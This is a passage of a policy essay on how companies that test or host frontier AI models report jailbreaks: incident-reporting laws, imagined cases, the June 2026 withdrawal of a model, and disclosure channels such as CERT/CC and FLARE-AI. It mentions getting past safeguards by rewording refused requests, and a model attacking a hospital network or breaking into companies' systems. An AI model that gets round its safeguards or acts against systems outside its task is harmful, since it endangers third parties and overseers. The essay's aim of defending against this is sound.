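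Partners may also have to report incidents under rules that are not specific to AI. A company listed on an American stock exchange must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. This rule applies to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and now Anthropic.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report substantial incidents to the US cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and set a new target of May 2026.

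The EU's NIS2 directive applies to larger companies in many important sectors, including cloud computing. A company must give the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

All three sets of rules mainly cover attacks on the company's own systems and services. They could cover a break-in at a cloud host, but wouldn't normally apply if a researcher there found that another company's model answers a forbidden request.

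### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five imaginary cases. The state column assumes the New York and Illinois laws are already in force.

| Case | Developer's duty in the three states | Developer's duty in the EU | Partner's own duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An investor's researcher finds a narrow jailbreak | None | None, unless someone uses it to cause serious harm | None under the AI laws |
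| Outsiders reach a restricted model through a contractor's login | None, because a login doesn't give access to the weights | Possibly, if it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | Possibly under general cyber rules, if someone also broke into the contractor's systems |
| A partner's employee sells flaws that the model found | None for the sale | None, until an attack using the flaws causes serious harm | Usually none for the sale; more likely if the flaws are in the partner's own systems and someone attacks them |
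| Thieves steal model weights from a cloud host | None, unless the theft results in death or injury | Five days under the code | Probably, under securities rules if the theft is material and under NIS2 if it is significant |
| A partner's employee carries out a deadly attack with the model's help | Depends on the weapon, the number of victims and how closely the employee supervised the model | Ten days under the code | None under the AI laws; other laws may apply |

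The state rules on stolen weights are surprisingly weak, because a developer doesn't have to report a theft to the state until the thieves have hurt someone. Officials would probably want to know sooner, since whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, and the developer can't switch it off. If the cloud host is a listed company, investors might learn of the theft before the state's emergency office does.

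A deadly attack is harder to classify. Suppose an employee of a vetted customer uses Mythos 5 to disable a hospital network, and 60 patients die. If the employee directed every step, the attack had human supervision and seems to fall outside the definition of a catastrophic risk. If the employee gave the model a target and left it to work unsupervised, the attack may fall within the definition. The developer would have to decide which description fit better, perhaps from a few days of logs.

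If the model gave expert help with a chemical weapon, supervision doesn't matter, but the number of victims still does. An attack that injured 20 people and did little property damage would probably be below the threshold. Under the EU's definition, one death would be enough if the model's involvement led to it, even indirectly.

In practice, a developer would probably report what it knew after 60 deaths, and the police would soon ask for its records. The legal gap matters more for events before an attack, such as someone selling the flaws or lending a login, because a warning then might still prevent the attack.

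### The June order and Anthropic's promises

Some of these earlier warnings could go to a clearinghouse, a body that receives reports of flaws, assesses them and passes them to everyone affected. Section 2(d) of the presidential order of June 2, 2026, established one for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, run by several federal agencies.

The clearinghouse seems best suited to flaws in ordinary software, such as the thousands that Glasswing members have found. Its title doesn't make clear whether it would also accept flaws in an AI model's safeguards, such as a way past Fable 5's classifiers. A presidential order directs federal agencies and doesn't normally create a duty for private companies, so a partner that finds a flaw can choose whether to report it to the clearinghouse.

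Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse when it announced Fable 5's return on June 30. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It said it would let the government test the safeguards it builds in response and share its reports on malicious users before publishing them.

These promises cover much that state law leaves out. Anthropic would notify the government of a significant jailbreak even if no one had been hurt yet, and a partner's employee who sold flaws might count as part of a pattern of misuse. So if a partner reports a jailbreak privately to Anthropic, the government may hear about it too.

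But the promises set no deadline, and Anthropic decides what is significant. It didn't promise to notify other developers, its cloud hosts or its customers. Anthropic made these promises in a company announcement, which it could revise.

California's law offers one way to make such promises more binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework. If a developer promised in its framework to report every significant jailbreak within three days, the state could fine it up to $1 million for breaking that promise. However, this may encourage cautious companies to promise less.

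In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that rules of this kind should become law and apply equally to every frontier developer. Equal rules would help a company that fears it will lose customers if it reports more problems than its competitors.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

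Neither deadline requires a company to report a flaw in another company's model. The auditors could still help, for example by checking whether a developer records the reports it receives from partners and how quickly it acts on them. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the partners most likely to send such reports, aren't among the six companies.

Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with six countries. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. This is closer to what a partner needs, because Microsoft, a partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI, made the promise itself. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, Google and Meta did not sign it.

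### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The government would then have a power designed for withdrawing models, instead of having to adapt export controls as it did in June.

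The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, has the clearest consequences for reporting. The July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), borrows much of its wording from the state laws but sets a lower threshold for what counts as an incident. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. Unauthorised access to model weights would be enough, so a developer would have to report the theft of weights from its cloud host even if no one had been injured.

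A narrow jailbreak or a borrowed login would probably not count, since neither gives access to the weights. The July text of Trahan's bill let members of the public, including a partner's employees, report incidents, but it had no whistleblower protection for them. Trahan has since revised the bill, which Transformer says still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. A partner's test results could then matter most while officials were deciding whether to approve the model. In June, Amazon's finding reached the government two days after Fable 5 became public. Officials would still need reports after approval, because testers may find the most important jailbreak only once millions of people are using the model.

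The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials might then learn of a partner's report without anyone having to call the White House. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could have covered the tests in which Claude broke into real companies' systems, even though an outside evaluator had built the test environments. Developers would have a strong reason to inspect partners' environments more closely, and perhaps to require by contract that partners compensate them for harm caused by the partners' mistakes.

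Liability for unintended actions is less suited to deliberate misuse. If a partner's employee tells a model to attack a hospital and it does, the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, little would change for partners before the second half of 2028.

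## Whom a partner should tell first

The law usually lets a partner decide whether and where to report a jailbreak. The partner can tell the developer and wait for a fix, warn the government at once, or send the finding to a clearinghouse that alerts everyone affected. It can also decide that the model did nothing worth reporting.

### The developer first

The argument for telling the developer first has three premises:

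1. Only the developer can repair the model. A partner can stop its own staff from using it and a government can force it offline, but neither can retrain a classifier.
2. Everyone who learns the technique could leak it. A software flaw usually takes some skill to exploit, whereas a jailbreak may be a few sentences that anyone can paste.
3. Waiting costs little, because the developer of a hosted model repairs it once for every user. A software maker has to wait for its customers to install an update.

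If these premises hold, telling the developer first shortens the time in which an attacker could use the technique, and the partner can still tell others later. The developer can also search its logs for anyone who has already used the technique.

The first premise fails for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't change the copies on other people's machines. Whether the third holds depends on how hard the repair is. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build its new classifier and clear it with the government.

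The main objection to telling the developer first is that it may ignore or dismiss the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper emailed to xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

A large partner is harder to ignore, since Andy Jassy could presumably have phoned Dario Amodei. But the developer can still decide that the finding is minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the June shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This account comes from one anonymous source and gives only one side, and Anthropic may have had a day or less to respond.

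A partner can reduce this risk by giving the developer a deadline after which the partner will tell someone else. The deadline has to be shorter for more dangerous findings. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its general bug bounty within three business days. If Amazon had sent its finding on June 10 under the same target, Anthropic could have acknowledged it as late as June 15, three days after the June 12 shutdown. Anthropic has since said that it is setting up a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock and will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. A partner reporting a jailbreak that severe could reasonably expect an answer within hours.

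Telling the developer first can also result in no one else being told. In the terms of its general bug bounty, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. If the same technique works on a competitor's model, the competitor may not hear about it until then.

### The government at once

Suppose a researcher at a cloud host finds that a public model will carry out an attack on a hospital network from start to finish. The hospitals never agreed to this risk. They could reduce it by disconnecting their weakest systems, but only if somebody warns them, and the developer has no easy way to reach thousands of hospitals. A government can reach them more easily, and its intelligence agencies may know whether an attacker already has the technique. The developer also has a reason to dispute how serious the problem is, so if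 the warning has to wait for the developer to agree, the hospitals may stay exposed for days.

CNAS also points out that if a jailbreak enables more people to attack computer systems, government officials can help strengthen the likely targets as well as deal with the model.

This argument holds only if the capability is both severe and new. If Anthropic was right that other models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the hospitals had nothing new to prepare for.

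The events of June also showed how badly a warning to the government can be handled. A chief executive phoned Treasury Secretary Bessent when nobody had agreed on a technical assessment. Bessent doesn't oversee CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

A partner can't control what officials do with a warning. Jassy reportedly expressed concern about all frontier models, but the order applied only to one company's. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, cited the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether the order was based on objective security concerns.

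Partners outside the United States must also decide which government to tell. A South Korean company might reasonably go to its own government, which can warn Korean hospitals but can't order an American developer to do anything. If partners in 15 countries did the same, a secret technique could soon reach 15 governments, and some of their intelligence services might prefer to use it.

Many of these problems come from the route the warning took. If Amazon's researchers had sent a written report to CAISI and Anthropic at the same time, technical staff on both sides could have discussed the same evidence. The office receiving the report would need people who could test a jailbreak at short notice, including at weekends. Reporting this way wouldn't remove a government's political motives, but it would leave a record that Congress or a court could use to check the decision.

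### Coordinated disclosure at CERT/CC

Software security has a third approach, in which a neutral body tells everyone affected and sets a publication date. The best-known example is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a component that 20 companies build into their routers. The researcher reports it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform. CERT/CC staff review the report, work out whose products are affected and bring those companies into a private discussion. The companies prepare fixes during an embargo, when everyone keeps the details confidential. CERT/CC then publishes a notice and can give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that lets customers check whether they have the fix.

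By default, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, even if a company has no fix ready, though it can change the date in unusual circumstances. This gives the companies time to fix the flaw but doesn't let any of them keep it secret indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the arrangement as a hard-won compromise between researchers and software makers.

The argument for doing the same with jailbreaks is that one technique often works on several developers' models, and the partner that finds it may not know which ones or be able to test them all. A coordinator with no model of its own can find out which models are affected. It has less reason to delay than a developer would, and less reason to exaggerate than a competitor would. Telling the developers and the government at the same time also means neither has to rely on the other's account.

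The embargo could be shorter for a jailbreak of a hosted model than for a software flaw, since users have nothing to install. But a classifier that blocks one wording may miss a variation, so publishing the technique may help attackers even after the repair. A recipe for a biological weapon also stays dangerous after the model stops giving it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or an agreed period.

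### Who would run a clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would check the identity of anyone who submits a finding, grade the finding, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish their findings and would pay them a bounty from a fund the developers pay into. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

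CNAS would give the central role to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive the reports, reproduce and rate them, share information among agencies and authorise publication. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

The two plans differ most over who can keep a finding secret. Under the first, the embargo eventually ends. CNAS would have officials authorise disclosure in a way that minimises security risk but sets no time limit, so an agency that wanted to use a jailbreak itself, or to avoid embarrassment, could keep postponing publication. But a private clearinghouse couldn't order a developer to do anything, and its income would depend partly on the companies it graded.

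Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse set up under the June 2 order, covers a different kind of flaw. The order (Federal Register, 2026) describes voluntary collaboration with industry to find, validate and repair "software vulnerabilities". According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages the clearinghouse, and officials worked with Carnegie Mellon on the platform that receives outside reports. The White House (2026) said in its July announcement that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports.

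An Amazon engineer who uses Mythos to find a flaw in a web server can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but one who finds a way past Mythos's own safeguards may not be able to. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool added in August that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them. Both functions would also be useful for jailbreak reports if officials widened Gold Eagle's scope to include them.

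Nvidia and its partners have also drafted a framework for sharing findings after breaches (Mboizi, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*). It would apply later than most reports from partner companies, which concern something an attacker might do.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that turns one report about an AI flaw into a standard file for many recipients. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw. The forms also differed in length, with 53 fields in one and seven in another. Eight of the 12 systems coordinated in some way with other organisations, but recipients didn't share reports by default, so the person who found a flaw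 usually had to contact every affected company.

With FLARE-AI, the reporter answers a few questions about the type of problem and then sees only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The tool suggests recipients, such as developers, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents, and the reporter chooses among them. Reporters who don't trust the tool to send the report can download the file and send it themselves. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

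CERT/CC handles a report sent this way through its normal process. Its staff will review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with developers and with companies that build products on the same model, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. A partner that reported only to the developer might never reach those companies.

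FLARE-AI launched on July 1 as a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed by then to receive its reports directly. It can deliver a finding to Anthropic and CERT/CC within minutes, but they would still have to make the hardest decision, which is how serious the finding is. The same group of researchers had earlier proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" to manage that kind of work, and Myers, writing for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the group was in talks about a pilot.

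### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In June, Amazon and Anthropic already had a confidential way to share jailbreaks. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The other participants are Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published a month before the Fable release, lists jailbreaks among the flaws the agreement covers.

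A company that receives information under the agreement may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or testing its own models. Amazon could therefore warn a competitor such as Google about a technique without letting it use the details in a sales campaign. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, and that the forum's legal arrangements protected intellectual property and complied with competition law.

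Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has said whether Amazon used this channel for its Fable 5 finding. The agreement is voluntary, so Amazon didn't have to use it. As of May, the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and planned to admit other frontier developers. A bank or telephone company that uses Mythos but trains no frontier models would have to report its findings another way.

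### Delay, leaks and liability

A clearinghouse could add delay when hours may matter, because its staff have to read the report, reproduce its findings and find the right contacts. It could avoid much of this delay by forwarding a credible report to the developer immediately and grading it afterwards. It could also send officials the same early warning, marked as unconfirmed, although the June events suggest that some might act on it anyway.

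Leaks are harder to avoid, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. For illustration, if each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a technique during the embargo, the chance of a leak would be about 3% with three recipients and 11% with 12. A clearinghouse could limit the risk by giving the full technique only to developers whose models are vulnerable and a general warning to everyone else. But it would still hold a collection of working jailbreaks that thieves would want. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't explained how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data.

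Developers may also decline to take part because they fear lawsuits or penalties. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a voluntary forum can trigger a legal duty to report. It wants sharing among companies to stay separate from reporting to regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that alerts companies and regulators at the same time.

The forum's concern is strongest when a developer volunteers information about its own model. If a partner finds the jailbreak, the clearinghouse can learn about it even if the developer isn't candid. But the clearinghouse still needs the developer to answer its messages and fix the model, so a frightened developer could slow the process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers would benefit from hearing about jailbreaks before someone uses them in an attack. That is true of the industry as a whole,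 but a company's lawyers may care more about a document that a court could see later.

### When no report may be needed

Some findings may not need to be reported. If a model helps an engineer find and repair a flaw, it is doing what the developer built it to do. If other available models give the same help, attackers gain nothing from this one. Reporting also has drawbacks, since officials may overreact, the developer may tighten its classifiers, and reviewers have less time for more serious findings.

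Much of this argument comes from Moussouris, although she was criticising the government's reaction rather than Amazon's decision to report. She wrote that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. In another essay, she argued that flaws still exist even if a model's guardrails make them harder to find.

The argument's weakness is that the partner often can't know whether the premises are true. Amazon's researchers could see that Fable 5 had found flaws, but somebody had to run the same tasks on other developers' models to know that this help was ordinary. Anthropic published such a comparison only at the end of June.

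A harmless answer can also reveal a fault in the safeguards. Anthropic would probably want to know that rewording a refused request had got an answer from Fable 5, even if every flaw in the test was already public. The argument is therefore a stronger reason for not calling the White House than for not telling Anthropic. A partner could send a borderline finding to the developer as an ordinary, low-severity bug report, and escalate it only if new evidence made it look worse.

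### Amazon as investor and rival

Whoever receives a partner's report has to decide how far to trust it. People tend to believe a warning more when it hurts the person who gives it, and there is a good statistical reason for this. The odds that a problem is serious, after a warning, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio:

chance of a warning if the problem is serious ÷ chance of a warning if it is minor

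Suppose one in ten findings is serious. An investor that stands to lose money might warn about half of the serious problems but only 5% of the minor ones, a ratio of 10. Its warning would raise the chance that a problem is serious from 10% to about 53%. A rival that stands to gain might warn about 90% of the serious problems and 60% of the minor ones, a ratio of 1.5. Its warning would raise the chance to only about 14%.

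The percentages are made up, and Amazon was both an investor and a rival, so its ratio could fall anywhere between these two. It probably had more money at stake as an investor. At the price of Anthropic's November stock sale, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $1.6 billion on paper. Amazon's Nova models seem unlikely to have gained as much from a few weeks without Fable 5, though Amazon hasn't published figures that would settle this.

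However, Amazon had other interests. It was already offering Fable 5 to its own cloud customers and might have shared the blame if one of them had used it in an attack. A warning protected Amazon from being accused of having known and kept quiet. Jassy may also have expected a private conversation about AI in general, with no effect on Anthropic's value. In that case, the call was less clearly against Amazon's interests than it later appeared.

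### Three remedies for conflicts of interest

A partner could disclose in every report any stake in the developer, any competing product and who ordered the test, which would take minutes. This would have added little to Amazon's report, because officials could easily have known that Amazon was both an investor and a competitor. A disclosure would have been more useful from the other companies that called in June. The public still doesn't know who they were, so nobody outside the government can judge whether they were worried customers or rivals with something to gain. Even with a disclosure, readers would have to decide for themselves how much to discount the warning.

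A partner's motives matter less when other people independently reproduce its result. But their test has to address the point in dispute, which in June was whether Fable 5's answers gave attackers anything new. Simply repeating Amazon's prompts would not have settled that question, because it would only have confirmed what everyone already accepted.

Reproducing a partner's results can't show what the partner chose not to test. In her account of Amazon's paper, Katie Moussouris names only Anthropic models. The reason may be innocent, since Amazon sells those models and its staff use them. But a rival could mislead officials with accurate results by testing only its competitor's products. A partner's report should therefore state which models the researchers tested and why they left others out.

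The third remedy is to separate the testers from commercial management. A partner could let its security researchers send findings to the developer and, in serious cases, to a clearinghouse, without approval from anyone responsible for sales or investments. Executives would hear about the report but couldn't rewrite or stop it. The company's rules could also require a chief executive who raised the subject with officials to refer them to the researchers and the written report.

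Such a rule might have changed the June events more than a declaration would have. Bessent would have had a technical contact from the start, and Jassy's summary would have mattered less. But managers at a cloud host have good reasons to know about a flaw in a model they sell, and some may have a legal duty to act on it. They also set the researchers' budget and can decide which models to test. At a small evaluator, the same person might run the tests and negotiate the contracts, which makes separation impractical.

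### The reporting channels in practice

A partner's choice also depends on which reports each channel accepts. The table combines Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August review with the programmes' published terms and descriptions.

| Channel | What it accepts | What the reporter may tell others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks from anyone, without payment | May tell other affected developers; may publish once the timing is coordinated with Anthropic |
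| Anthropic's general bug bounty, May 2026 terms | Flaws in its code and infrastructure; it directs jailbreaks to an email address | Nothing about a vulnerability before Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for biological, chemical and similar dangers | Jailbreaks from approved researchers who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without the company's consent |
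| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks, where a disclosure programme exists | Depends on the programme |
| FLARE-AI | Any flaw or incident in any AI system | The reporter chooses the recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, from participating companies | Only other participants, for safety and security purposes |

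Anthropic's Fable 5 programme is the most open of the developers' channels, but it covers only that model and only cybersecurity. A vetted customer that found a way to get help with biological weapons would need to report it through a different channel, probably one with stricter secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity channel after the government forced Fable 5 offline.

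Non-disclosure agreements are useful because publishing a working jailbreak too early may help an attacker, but some never expire. Anthropic's biological programme forbids disclosure even of jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is unclear whether a researcher who has signed an agreement may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They propose explicit exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

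Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. When they tried the reporting buttons in Google's product, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the technique that produced it, and they got no acknowledgement.

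For a partner, a private contract may matter more than any public programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms of Project Glasswing in May. Members previously had to keep their findings inside the programme. The new terms let them share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public at their discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

Anthropic wrote this change with flaws in ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear whether a way to bypass Claude's own safeguards counts as a finding. If it does, and if Amazon's researchers were working under Glasswing, the terms probably allowed Amazon to inform the government. Responsible disclosure would normally have meant telling Anthropic first and giving it some time to respond. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, but because of the missing date, it is impossible to judge whether Amazon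 gave it time to respond.

### Employees who disagree with their employer

The researcher who finds a jailbreak rarely decides what happens to it. Suppose an engineer at a cloud host thinks a finding is critical, but a manager decides to say nothing because the model is selling well. The engineer should first find out whether the company has already told the developer in confidence. A company can prevent many of these disputes by telling staff when their findings were reported, to whom, and what the reply was.

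If the company really has stayed silent, the engineer can ask for a written reason and for a second opinion from someone outside the sales team. Reporting the problem outside the company is easier to justify when the danger is severe, nobody who could fix it knows about it, and the manager can't give a security reason for waiting. It is harder to justify when the problem is a borderline answer that several other models would also give.

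The engineer may lose their job for reporting outside the company, since whistleblower laws protect few employees of partner companies. The FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's HackerOne programme, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. FLARE-AI also accepts them. Even an anonymous report may identify the engineer, because only a few dozen people at the company may have access to the model, and the developer's logs may show which account sent the prompts in the report. The engineer can reduce this risk by describing the technique without copying the original prompts, though the developer will then find the technique harder to reproduce.

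A researcher may instead think that the company is about to exaggerate a minor finding, perhaps because an executive wants to impress officials or damage a competitor. The researcher could ask to attach a short dissent to the report, listing what the model refused to do and which comparisons are missing. If the company sends the warning without the dissent, the researcher could offer the same facts to the developer or to the officials who received the warning. Doing so carries much the same risk of being fired as exposing an employer that stays silent, and the researcher may have only hours to decide, as anyone at Amazon who disagreed with Jassy's warning would have had in June.
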